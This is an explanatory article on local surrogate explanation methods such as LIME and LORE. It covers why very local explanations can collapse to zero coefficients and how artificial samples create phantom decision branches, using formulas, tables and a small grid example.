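# The locality-fidelity paradox and phantom decision boundaries in local explanations built from artificial samples

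## What is a local surrogate explanation, and why is it built from artificial samples?

A local surrogate explanation explains one prediction of a complex model by fitting a much simpler model that imitates it near that case. It is mostly used for models that people can't interpret directly, such as neural networks or forests of several hundred decision trees. The term *locality-fidelity paradox* covers two failures of the method. The simple model can collapse when the region it covers becomes very small, and it can contain decision boundaries that are far from any real case. Both failures are related to where the method gets its data.

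Suppose a bank decides on loans with a neural network. Each application is a row in a table, with columns, usually called *features*, for age, job, income and so on. The network refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and the clerk wants to know why. The refused application is the *target instance*. The program that produces the explanation, the *explainer*, treats the network as a *black box*, which means it uses only the inputs it submits and the outputs it gets back. It makes up several thousand other applications, the *artificial samples*, and gets the network's decision on each. It then fits a model to those decisions that is small enough to read, such as a formula with a few terms or a short decision tree. This model is the *local surrogate*, and the set of inputs used to fit it is the *neighbourhood*. The basic version of the procedure makes little or no use of *real records*,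 the applications in the bank's files that people actually made.

The best-known methods of this kind date from 2016 to 2020, and people still use and extend them. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies one of them, LIME, to models that detect faults and predict energy use. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists thirteen earlier variants of LIME and adds a new one.

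### LIME: a weighted linear fit

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any black box. Here f is the black box, x is the target instance and z is an artificial sample. The procedure has four steps.

1. LIME draws N artificial samples by perturbing feature values.
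2. It submits each sample to the black box and stores the output f(z) as a label. For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one class, here "refuse".
3. It gives each sample a weight that falls with distance from the target: πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ, the *bandwidth*, sets how fast the weight falls. A sample at distance zero weighs 1, one at distance σ about 0.37, one at distance 2σ about 0.02.
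4. It fits a linear formula with only a few terms to the labels, by weighted least squares. Errors on heavy samples therefore cost more than errors on light ones.

The general statement behind these steps is a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of the prediction on x, and G is the family of admissible surrogates, from which the procedure picks one, g. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f where πₓ puts the weight. Ω measures how complicated g is, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of terms in a formula. In the linear case the loss is

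L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with the sum running over all samples. The symbol z′ stands for the sample in a simplified form that a person can read, usually a string of ones and zeros, and g(z′) = w · z′ is the linear formula with coefficients w. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for formulas with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for longer ones. Solving that exactly is intractable, so they first choose K features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives most coefficients to zero, and then compute the coefficients of those K by least squares. The user receives the K coefficients: low income pushes towards refusal by so much, a long employment pushes the other way by so much.

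*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in full how the Python package applies this outline to tables. By default, the package divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of a training table, so that each bin holds a quarter of the records. To make a sample, it picks one of the four bins for each feature with equal probability, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, whose mean and spread come from the records in that bin. The simplified form z′ has a 1 for every feature on which the sample and target share a bin and a 0 for every other, and D² is the number of zeros. Each coefficient therefore belongs to a statement such as "income lies in the lowest quarter". The final fit uses ridge regression, which slightly penalises large coefficients, but with the default 5,000 samples and an ordinary bandwidth, Garreau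 and von Luxburg could not distinguish the result from plain least squares.

The program draws each feature separately, so the samples don't preserve the correlations between features in the training table. It can easily produce a 19-year-old with twenty years of employment. The draws also spread over the whole range of every feature, wherever the target lies. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the result as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, with the weights counteracting this.

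That counterbalance is weak at the default setting. The LIME package's documentation gives the default bandwidth as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With this bandwidth, and with the kernel as Garreau and von Luxburg write it, using 2σ² in place of σ², an artificial applicant who misses the target's bin on every feature has a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for an applicant who matches on every feature. This holds for any number of features.

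### Trees, rules and counterfactuals

A list of coefficients ranks the features but does not show where a decision would change. A decision tree shows this because it tests an input against one condition after another until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) proposed LORE, which fits such a tree to artificial samples. The clerk above comes from the paper's loan example. In the tree, the clerk meets the conditions "age at most 25", "job is clerk" and "income at most 900", and reaches a leaf marked "deny".

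Such a path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a *branch*. Joining its conditions with "and" turns it into a *rule*: if age ≤ 25 and job = clerk and income ≤ 900, then deny. A rule covers an input that meets all its conditions, and the rule that covers the target instance is LORE's answer to the question why. The other branches have a use too. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the target instance that would receive a different prediction, and every branch with the opposite outcome describes a set of candidates. LORE counts how many conditions of each such branch the target fails:

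| Branch that ends in "grant" | What the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | income |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | job |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, job = other | age, job |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | age, income |

It keeps the branches with the lowest count, here the first two, and then alters the target just enough to enter each of them. The count treats all changes alike, although, as Guidotti and colleagues remark, nobody can lower their age. According to the surrogate, the clerk would have received the loan with either an income slightly above 900 or a different job. The network itself may decide differently, which one can check by submitting the altered applications to it.

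The tree depends on its neighbourhood, and LORE builds that with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates of a population and recombines them. It grows two populations of equal size, one for the target's own decision and one for the opposite decision. Each begins as identical copies of the target and passes through ten generations. In each generation the algorithm selects the fittest candidates, swaps runs of feature values between pairs of them, and replaces some values at random with others from the feature's observed distribution. Swapping turns (25, clerk, 10k, yes) and (30, other, 5k, no) into (25, other, 5k, yes) and (30, clerk, 10k, no). For the first population the fitness of a candidate is

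fitness(z) = I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

where I[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A close neighbour with the right decision scores almost 2. The target itself scores exactly 1, and anything with the wrong decision scores less than 1. For the second population the first term rewards a different decision instead. Together the two populations form a roughly balanced set that crowds around the black box's boundary near the target, and LORE fits a tree to it with C4.5, a standard tree-building algorithm.

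Rasouli and Yu objected in *EXPLAN* (2020) that a genetic search may neglect the diversity of its samples in favor of fitness. Their method, also called EXPLAN, draws samples from the distribution of the training data (3,000 in their experiments) and moves them closer to the target. To do this, it trains a random forest on the black box's labels and splits each of the forest's predictions into contributions from individual features. Where a sample and the target differ in a feature but the contributions agree, EXPLAN replaces the sample's value with the target's, which removes distance that doesn't affect the prediction.

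EXPLAN next selects representative samples. It groups the samples by the black box's label, adds the target to each group, splits each group into two clusters and keeps the cluster containing the target. It repeats the split as long as that cluster holds at least a set minimum number of samples, which was 250 in the experiments. The third step balances the classes with SMOTE, which creates new members of the smaller class by interpolation: x_new = xᵢ + λ(x_zi − xᵢ), where x_zi is a near neighbour of xᵢ and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The last step fits a C4.5 tree to the black box's labels on the resulting set. For a 30-year-old single man in the Adult census data, whom the black box placed in the lower income class, the tree's rule was age at most 30, no capital gain and at most 44 working hours a week.

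*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced Anchor, which builds a single rule instead of fitting a surrogate tree. It adds conditions one at a time until, with high probability, at least 95% of the artificial samples that meet the rule receive the target's prediction. Among the rules that reach this precision, it selects the one that applies to the largest share of the artificial samples. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up Anchor's search by reusing earlier rules.

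### Why the samples are artificial

There are usually too few real applications resembling the refused one to fit the surrogate. The German credit data, a common test set for these methods, has 1,000 records with 20 features. Dividing just five features into quartiles gives 1,024 cells, or about one record per cell if the features were independent, and one record is not enough to estimate five slopes. Widening the neighbourhood until it holds enough records makes it less local, and the widening needed differs from case to case. Rasouli and Yu make a similar criticism of nearest-neighbour selection, which takes the same number of neighbours for every target, with no way to tell whether that number is enough.

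The few nearby records also tend to get the same prediction as the target. If the network refuses an applicant by a wide margin, it refuses the applicants nearby too, and a tree fitted only to refusals has a single leaf and no decision boundary. Class imbalance makes this worse for members of the larger class; in the German data, 70% of the records are labelled "good". LORE's second population and EXPLAN's balancing step are both meant to guarantee that the surrogate has examples from each side of the boundary.

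Another reason to use artificial samples is that the explainer may not have the black box's training data. Guidotti and colleagues don't assume that a training set is available, or even that one exists, since the black box may be a set of hand-written rules. A customer's lawyer or an outside auditor may only have the right to submit inputs. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, note that LIME also works without the training data, except in its version for tables. But all of these methods need a black box that accepts as many inputs as the explainer wants to send. Guidotti and colleagues think this is realistic for a court case, or for a company that tests its own product.

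Artificial samples are useful because an explainer can generate as many as needed, as close as needed to the instance being explained, and on both sides of the decision boundary. But a black box returns a prediction for every row in the right format, including rows that no applicant could submit. Rasouli and Yu warn that Gaussian sampling ignores interactions between features and so may produce unlikely points. A surrogate tree treats the labels of these points like any others. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) calls the parts of a surrogate tree that arise in this way *phantom branches* and links them to counterfactuals that nobody could bring about.

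### Fidelity, locality and coverage

*Fidelity* is agreement between the surrogate and the black box on a stated set of inputs. It is a different thing from accuracy: a surrogate that faithfully reproduces a black box's mistakes has perfect fidelity. For numerical outputs such as probabilities the common measure is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the mean of the black box's outputs on the chosen inputs. The numerator is the surrogate's squared error and the denominator the total variation that it has to account for. A value of 1 means a perfect imitation. At 0 the surrogate does no better than the constant f̄, and below 0 it does worse.

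For class labels, LORE and EXPLAN measure fidelity with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If refusals are the class of interest, precision is the share of the surrogate's refusals that the black box also makes, and recall is the share of the black box's refusals that the surrogate reproduces. F1 equals 1 only if precision and recall both equal 1. KDD Lab's software documentation, *Welcome to LORE_sa*, explains fidelity more simply as the percentage of neighbourhood samples on which the surrogate and the black box agree.

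The phrase "on a stated set of inputs" is an important part of the definition. The explainer fits the surrogate on inputs from the *fitting distribution*, and the surrogate is scored on inputs from the *evaluation distribution*. The two distributions often coincide but need not, and *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that the same surrogate may receive different scores under different evaluation distributions. Rasouli and Yu report F1 scores on the target instances alone and on the neighbourhood samples. With a neural network trained on the German credit data, EXPLAN scored 1.000 on the targets and 0.981 on its neighbourhood samples, while LIME scored 0.930 and 0.037. Rasouli and Yu attribute LIME's low neighbourhood score mainly to its neighbourhood having too few samples of one class. Each method was scored on its own neighbourhood samples, so the gap between their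 neighbourhood scores reflects the neighbourhoods as much as the surrogates.

*Coverage* is the share of real records that satisfy a rule or fall into a branch. Ribeiro and colleagues define the word differently for Anchor, as the probability that a rule applies to an artificial sample. A rule can have high coverage by their definition and still apply to hardly any real applicants.

*Locality* is how close the neighbourhood stays to the target instance. The bandwidth σ controls it in LIME, the distance term in the fitness function controls it in LORE, and repeated clustering controls it in EXPLAN. Locality matters because all these methods assume that a model too complicated to describe as a whole is simple within a small enough region. Guidotti and colleagues more cautiously say there is a high chance that the boundary is clear and simple near a single point. The assumption can fail, and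 Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in the original LIME paper that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the target.

Where the assumption holds, a small bandwidth can make the explanation much more accurate. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper simulated a feature with a wave-shaped effect on the outcome, trained a random forest on the data, and had LIME explain a prediction on a falling stretch of the wave. With a bandwidth of 0.08, the fitted line had a slope of −4.5, which matches the forest's behaviour at that point. With a bandwidth of 2, the average slope was 0.64, which has the wrong sign for that prediction because the line summarised the whole wave. However, Gaudel and colleagues found that LIME's coefficients can all drop to zero when the bandwidth σ is very small, even though the assumption, taken literally, favours the smallest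 bandwidth possible.

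## Why can a more local explanation be less faithful?

Gaudel and colleagues ran LIME at several bandwidths to explain predictions on a table of wine measurements. At σ = 0.1 every coefficient was zero, so a reader would learn nothing about which measurements mattered. At σ = 0.75 and σ = 100 the coefficients were non-zero, but LIME ranked the measurements differently at the two settings. For the instances they plotted, the surrogate explained at most about 60% of the variation in the black box's output (an R² of about 0.6).

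The change in ranking isn't necessarily a mistake, since a line fitted to a small region and a line fitted to the whole table describe different things. The zeros are harder to justify, because if a black box is simpler in smaller regions, the surrogate at σ = 0.1 should have been the most faithful of the three, but it contained only zeros. This finding gave the "locality-fidelity paradox" its name.

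LIME can fail even when the black box is linear. Kopper tested it on a linear regression on three features, with true slopes of 4, −3 and 5. A linear surrogate can imitate such a model perfectly at any scale. LIME recovered the slopes over a wide range of bandwidths but failed when the bandwidth was very small. The fault therefore lies in how LIME uses the bandwidth, and irregularity in the black box near those wines is unlikely to be the general explanation.

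### Distant samples with tiny weights

LIME draws its samples without regard to σ, which it uses only afterwards to weight them. Gaudel and colleagues trace the collapse to this order of steps. Lowering σ reduces the weights of the samples already drawn but doesn't bring any of them closer to the target instance.

A sample at distance 0.5 from the target has weight exp(−0.25/σ²). This is almost exactly 1 at σ = 100, 0.64 at σ = 0.75, and e⁻²⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, at σ = 0.1. The target instance has distance zero, so its weight is always 1. If LIME draws 5,000 samples at this distance and sets σ to 0.1, their combined weight is less than a ten-millionth of the target's. The fit then depends on a single point, which determines the height of a line but not its slope.

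Drawing more samples is a poor remedy when there are many features. In LIME's default version for tabular data, a sample has a 1/4 chance of falling into the target's bin on any one feature. With ten features, about one sample in a million matches the target on all of them, and about 3 in 100,000 match on at least nine. A run of 5,000 samples will usually contain none that match on nine or more.

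### How the penalty produces zeros

The coefficients are zero because the weights are tiny and LIME's default fit is ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. That penalty doesn't shrink with the weights. Tiny weights alone wouldn't have this effect in ordinary weighted least squares, which depends only on the ratios between weights, so multiplying all of them by a million leaves the fitted line unchanged.

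The case of one feature shows the effect. Let sᵢ be the displacement of sample i from the target, Δᵢ the difference between the black box's outputs on the sample and on the target, and πᵢ the sample's weight. For a line through the target's own prediction, the penalised slope is

w = Σ πᵢsᵢΔᵢ / (Σ πᵢsᵢ² + λ)

Suppose the black box is exactly linear with slope β, so that Δᵢ = βsᵢ. Writing S for Σ πᵢsᵢ², the formula becomes w = β · S/(S + λ). With 5,000 samples at distance 0.5 and LIME's default λ of 1, the numbers are:

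| σ | Weight of each sample | S | Share of the true slope that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000017% |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 801 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1,250 | 99.9% |

At σ = 0.1, the samples contribute so little to the loss that a slope of zero, which eliminates the penalty, minimizes it. The surrogate then predicts the same value everywhere.

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) described this mechanism two years before the wine experiment. The paper adds that the ridge penalty is unjustified. Ridge regression helps with noisy data, where many different lines fit about equally well, but LIME's labels come straight from the black box and contain no noise. In the same year, Garreau and von Luxburg noted that the penalty makes no visible difference at ordinary bandwidths but begins to matter when the bandwidth is small.

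Removing the penalty removes the zero coefficients. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) considers features that are either present or absent, and a formula with a constant term and no penalty. It argues that as σ goes to zero, each feature's coefficient tends to the black box's output on the full input minus its output with that feature removed. The full input outweighs all the others, so it fixes one equation. The inputs missing a single feature have very small weights but still outweigh the rest, so they determine the remaining coefficients. The paper supports this with numerical evidence rather than a proof.

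That limit is informative, but it assumes a fit over every combination of present and absent features, and LIME has only a random selection of them. Without the penalty, the explanation is no longer empty but becomes unstable, because the slope depends mostly on the few samples that happen to lie closest. At σ = 0.1, a sample at distance 0.4 weighs about 8,000 times as much as one at distance 0.5. Another run draws different samples and may give a different slope. When Kopper fitted 100 surrogates at each bandwidth, the coefficients varied enormously when it was below about 0.1.

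### The same collapse in images

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) analysed the problem for image classifiers in *GLIME*. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels and makes each sample by keeping or blanking every patch with equal probability. The squared distance in their analysis is the number of blanked patches. With 20 patches and σ = 0.25, a typical sample has ten blanked patches and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample with one blanked patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, but only about 2 samples in 100,000 have one or none. With weights this small, the penalty dominates, as in the table above.

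Their experiments used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the network ResNet18. With 2,048 samples per picture, LIME's R² was close to zero at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. They also ran LIME with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At σ = 0.25 the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Stability improved clearly when they switched the weights off and only slightly when they switched the penalty off, which fits the account above.

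Tan and colleagues give 0.25 as LIME's default for images, but a default explanation of an image is not necessarily empty, because the weights depend on the distance as well as on σ. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* gives the default weight in LIME's popular implementation as exp(−(1 − √(k/d))²/σ²), where k of the d patches remain, and takes σ² to be 0.25 for images. By that formula, a picture with half its patches blanked has a weight of 0.71, not 10⁻⁷⁰. The default for tables is also far from small enough to make the weights collapse, as the previous section showed. The collapse is mainly a risk for users who want a local explanation and so make the bandwidth small relative to the distances between the samples and the target.

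Tan and colleagues propose building the weights into the sampling. In their GLIME-Binomial variant, each patch stays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and all samples count equally. With unlimited samples, this gives the same explanation as LIME. They prove that a sample size growing with e^(4/σ²) is enough for the explanation to stabilize, whereas their bound for LIME grows with 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²). Both bounds give sufficient sample sizes, so they don't prove that LIME needs that many. In experiments at σ = 0.25, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME was still unstable with 2,000.

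This result is less reassuring than it looks. At σ = 0.25, the formula gives each patch a probability of about one in ten million of disappearing, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the intact picture. Ten seeds would then agree perfectly, but only because their samples were identical. The factor e^(4/σ²) in the guarantee is about 6 × 10²⁷ at this bandwidth, which gives little reason to think that 400 samples are enough. The problem arises because each patch is either present or absent, so a sample can't differ from the target by only a little.

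### s-LIME: moving the samples closer

In 2022, Gaudel and colleagues proposed s-LIME, which avoids this difficulty. It draws samples from a continuous distribution of width σ and gives them all equal weight, so a smaller σ moves the samples towards the target without reducing their influence.

What the surrogate becomes in the limit follows from a short calculation. Take one feature, and samples x + s whose displacements s are symmetric around zero with variance σ². If the black box f is smooth, then close to x

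f(x + s) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·s + ½f″(x)·s²

The least-squares slope is the average of s·f(x + s) divided by the average of s². In the Taylor expansion of f(x + s) around x, the first term adds nothing to the slope because the displacements s average to zero, and the third adds nothing because they are symmetric around zero. The second term gives the derivative, f′(x). With several features, the coefficients tend to the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes with each feature.

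The fit improves as well. If the displacements are normally distributed and f′(x) isn't zero, the line fails to explain roughly σ²f″(x)²/(2f′(x)²) of the black box's variation, so halving σ cuts the unexplained share to a quarter of its size. For a smooth black box, a smaller neighbourhood therefore does give a more faithful line, as intuition suggests. If the black box is a logistic regression, the fit should be almost perfect, since its S-shaped curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. A fixed ridge penalty could still spoil the fit when σ is very small, because the displacements shrink but the penalty doesn't. With 5,000 samples, λ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the penalised slope would be only a third of the true one.

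Tan and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on images. Their variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise of width σ to the picture instead of blanking patches. It gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples at σ = 0.25, and its R² was generally higher than LIME's. SmoothGrad, an earlier method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, fits into the same framework and becomes the plain gradient as σ goes to zero.

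### Why trees and forests are an exception

Gaudel and colleagues point out that the repair fails for decision trees and random forests. A tree divides the input space into boxes and returns one value in each. A forest averages many trees, so its output is also constant within boxes, but the boxes are smaller and more numerous. In both cases, the gradient is zero everywhere except on the edges of the boxes, where it doesn't exist.

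Suppose the bank uses a forest, and the nearest income at which its output for the clerk changes is 900. If the clerk's income is 800 and σ is 10, practically every sample gets the same output. All coefficients are then zero, so the explanation is again empty, and R² is undefined because the outputs don't vary.

The forest's surrogate is empty for a different reason. On the wine data at σ = 0.1, the zeros were an artefact of the bandwidth, which left the samples with no influence, so the surrogate would have been flat whatever the black box did. For the forest, the zeros are correct, because raising the clerk's income from 800 to 810 changes nothing. The surrogate is faithful but still useless to the clerk, who wants to know what would change the outcome.

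A useful explanation of a forest needs a σ large enough for the samples to cross several steps, so that the line can describe the slope of the staircase. Kopper could obtain a sensible slope from a random forest with a bandwidth of 0.08, presumably because the steps in that forest were much narrower than that. The same applies to any black box that returns only a decision, such as "grant" or "refuse", rather than a probability, because its output is a step function even if the underlying model is a smooth neural network.

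### How large should the neighbourhood be?

Neither the largest nor the smallest bandwidth works, so the bandwidth σ has to be somewhere in between. Gaudel and colleagues found that the best σ differs from instance to instance, and users of s-LIME have to choose it themselves.

Before s-LIME, Kopper proposed balancing fit and stability by using the smallest bandwidth that still gives stable coefficients. In a simulation where one feature had an effect only below a threshold, bandwidths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the true slopes, but the usable range narrowed as the black box became more complicated. In real data on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, some days had a range of bandwidths that gave stable and local explanations, but for many others the explanation went directly from unstable to global as the bandwidth increased.

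OptiLIME, the method of Visani and colleagues, searches for the largest bandwidth that still reaches a required R², such as 0.9. It drops the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, R² rose and the coefficients became less stable as the bandwidth shrank on a one-dimensional test function, so among the bandwidths that meet the requirement, the largest gives the most stable coefficients. The search scores each bandwidth by its R² up to the required level and subtracts any excess from that level. If the required R² is 0.9, a bandwidth with an R² of 0.95 scores 0.85.

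OptiLIME was applied to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features in the medical records of 14,407 people. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for one person aged 65 and by 0.79 points for another aged 49. The second person needed a smaller neighbourhood to reach the required R² and got a less stable explanation. The search took about two minutes per person.

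The required R² offers limited protection when the bandwidth is small. If only two samples have much weight, a line fits both perfectly, whatever the black box does elsewhere. For a similar reason, Kopper warns that the fit can look excellent at extremely small bandwidths, where "local" refers to a single observation.

Later researchers have tried to do without a bandwidth. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) divide the range of each feature into stretches where the black box's predictions follow a straight line. They then fit the surrogate to the training records that share the target's stretch on every feature, so the black box's behaviour determines the size of the neighbourhood. The method still has a distance threshold, but they say it is much less sensitive to that setting.

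Their comparison with LIME shows that few claims about bandwidth hold in general. The table gives the surrogate's average absolute error on the target instance itself, for a model that predicts the remaining life of jet engines and one that predicts air temperature at Heathrow. Consistency measures how well repeated explanations of the same prediction agree, with 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method and bandwidth | Error, engines | Consistency, engines | Error, temperature | Consistency, temperature |
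|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 0.1 | 70.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| LIME, 0.5 | 70.84 | 0.63 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 1.0 | 66.95 | 0.73 | 4.66 | 0.94 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A small bandwidth gave LIME its lowest error on the temperature data and its highest on the engine data. The perfect score of 0.00 is weak evidence of faithfulness, because any surrogate that matches the model's prediction at the target earns it, even a completely flat one. The low consistency in the same row suggests that the coefficients behind that score were largely accidental. MASALA's perfect consistency is also less impressive than it seems, because its procedure has no randomness after the clustering.

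Tan and colleagues found that their explanations were usually most faithful in a neighbourhood with a radius larger than σ, the width of the sampling noise. This is partly because normally distributed noise of width σ on each of d features puts a typical sample about σ√d from the point being explained. Someone who wants an explanation for a given radius should therefore not set σ equal to it.

This work has not produced a standard rule for choosing the bandwidth. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that no criterion is widely accepted for real data, though smaller values worked better in its own simulation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls the choice a significant problem, especially with many features, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos still list it among LIME's difficulties. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*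 (2026) runs LIME with ridge regression, 200 samples and a fixed width of 0.1 "to preserve locality". This setup combines the conditions that produced the zeros on the wine data, but whether it causes a collapse depends on how far the samples lie from the target.

Recent evidence also suggests that greater locality can help. In the experiments of *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), both the theoretical guarantee and the measured error improved as the explanations became more local. The exception was Compas, a data set on reoffending by criminal defendants in the United States, and the paper suggests that the model trained on it had little local structure. This agrees with the calculation for s-LIME. An explanation can be faithful in a small neighbourhood as long as the black box varies inside it and the method has samples there.

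### How the name came to cover a second failure

So far, the paradox has meant that the surrogate loses its content as the neighbourhood shrinks. Szymon Bobek and Grzegorz Nalepa gave the term another meaning in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (versions from 2023 and 2024). Citing Gaudel and colleagues, they describe a "locality-fidelity paradox" in which local explanations misdescribe the model and are over-complicated and counterintuitive. They attribute this to the large number of artificial samples, which can lead to needlessly intricate boundaries or to "phantom explanations that rely solely on non-existing data samples".

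The 2022 paper didn't report this. Its surrogates were linear formulas, which have no branches, and at small bandwidths they were too simple. Gaudel and colleagues write that the surrogate may "degenerate" when the explanation is too local, meaning that it shrinks to nothing. Bobek and Nalepa cite them for a "degenerated" model, but describe one that is overcomplicated. Both papers also object to the idea that sampling around the target is enough to make an explanation faithful, which may be why the citation seemed natural.

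One name thus covers two separate failures. The surrogate can be empty, because the samples near the target have no influence or because the black box doesn't vary among them. It can also contain conditions and boundaries that the explainer learned from artificial inputs, in places where there are no real records. An empty surrogate can occur even when every sample is a realistic loan application, if the applications are far enough from the clerk's. The second failure can happen at any bandwidth that lets unrealistic applications into the fit.

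s-LIME addresses only the first failure. It controls how far the samples lie from the target and takes no account of where the real records are. A very small σ keeps the samples close to at least one real case, the target itself, but for a forest this is the setting that produces an empty explanation. Widening σ until the forest's answer changes restores the content, but it also lets in more of the implausible applicants that LIME's own sampling produces.

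## How do artificial samples produce phantom branches and over-complicated rules?

A grid of 36 points is enough to reproduce the second failure. Two features, x1 and x2, each take whole-number values from 1 to 6. The real data has 12 records, two at each of the points (1,1), (2,2) and so on up to (6,6), so x1 and x2 are always equal in it. The black box outputs 1 when x1 is at least 4 and x2 is at least 2, and 0 otherwise.

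A decision tree fitted to the 12 real records needs only one split, x1 ≥ 4, to get them all right. The black box's condition on x2 doesn't change its prediction for any of these records, because every record with x1 ≥ 4 also has x2 ≥ 4.

Now suppose that an explainer submits all 36 points of the grid to the black box and fits its tree to the answers. The split x1 ≥ 4 is right 33 times. It fails at (4,1), (5,1) and (6,1), where the black box answers 0 because x2 is too low. The tree learner therefore adds the split x2 ≥ 2 on the side where x1 ≥ 4, and reaches 36 out of 36. The finished tree has three leaves:

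| Leaf | Prediction | Artificial samples | Real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 < 4 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| x1 ≥ 4 and x2 ≥ 2 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| x1 ≥ 4 and x2 < 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last leaf is a phantom because three artificial samples created it and no real record reaches it. A target instance that is a real record can't fall into such a leaf, but the leaf still affects the target's explanation. The rule for a target at (5,5) is now "if x1 ≥ 4 and x2 ≥ 2, then 1". The second condition doubles the length of the rule and excludes no real record.

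The phantom leaf also supplies a counterfactual. LORE keeps the branches with the fewest failed conditions, and the point (5,5) fails one condition of each leaf that predicts 0, so LORE would keep both. One counterfactual lowers x1 to 3, and the other, from the phantom leaf, lowers x2 to 1. The black box does predict 0 at (5,1), so the second counterfactual is correct about the model, but no real record looks like that point. The first has the same problem even though its leaf contains six real records, because the smallest change that enters the leaf leads to (3,5), which is also off the diagonal.

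The artificial samples that create the phantom leaf also show that the black box relies mainly on x1. On the real records alone, x2 ≥ 4 is as good a split as x1 ≥ 4, so a learner could pick either. On the grid, x2 ≥ 4 is right only 21 times out of 36.

### Does a smaller neighbourhood remove the phantom leaf?

The explainer could sample only from a square around the target. With a radius of 2, the square contains the grid points whose x1 and x2 are both within 2 of the target's. Around (5,5), both features run from 3 to 6. No sample has x2 = 1, so the single split x1 ≥ 4 is right for every sample and the phantom leaf disappears.

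Around (2,2), both features run from 1 to 4. The black box answers 1 at (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4) but 0 at (4,1). The learner again adds the split x2 ≥ 2, and the phantom leaf survives on a single artificial sample. The result for every position that a real record occupies is as follows:

| Radius | No boundary at all | Only the split x1 ≥ 4 | Phantom leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1), (2,2), (5,5), (6,6) | (3,3), (4,4) | none |
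| 2 | (1,1), (6,6) | (4,4), (5,5) | (2,2), (3,3) |
| 3 | none | (5,5), (6,6) | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) |
| 4 | none | (6,6) | the other five |
| 5 | none | none | all six |

Shrinking the neighbourhood therefore helps only sometimes. At radius 1, four of the six targets get an empty explanation, much as a forest's explanation is empty when all samples fall on one step. At radius 3, four of the six get a phantom leaf. No radius works for (1,1) or (2,2), because a square too small to reach x1 = 4 contains no boundary, and a square that reaches it also contains (4,1).

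A square neighbourhood is drawn without regard to where the records lie. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), which uses a model of frost events, argues that a neighbourhood should therefore be not only close but also faithful to the observed distribution of the data. On the grid, a neighbourhood that follows the diagonal would give (2,2) the correct split once it included (4,4).

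### Where phantom branches come from

In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa define phantom branches as those that rest only on generated instances and cover no real data. In their tests on synthetic data, between 7% and 32% of the branches in LORE's trees were phantom. Whether a branch counts as phantom depends on which records one has. A single new record at (5,1) would turn the phantom leaf on the grid into an ordinary one.

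The most obvious cause is that explainers sample features independently. If a program draws x1 and x2 separately, each from its own observed distribution, all 36 grid points are equally likely. Only 6 of them lie on the diagonal, so five samples in six have a combination of values that no record has. The problem grows quickly with the number of related features. If a third feature always equalled the other two, only 6 of the 216 possible combinations would occur in the data, and about 97% of the samples would be off the diagonal.

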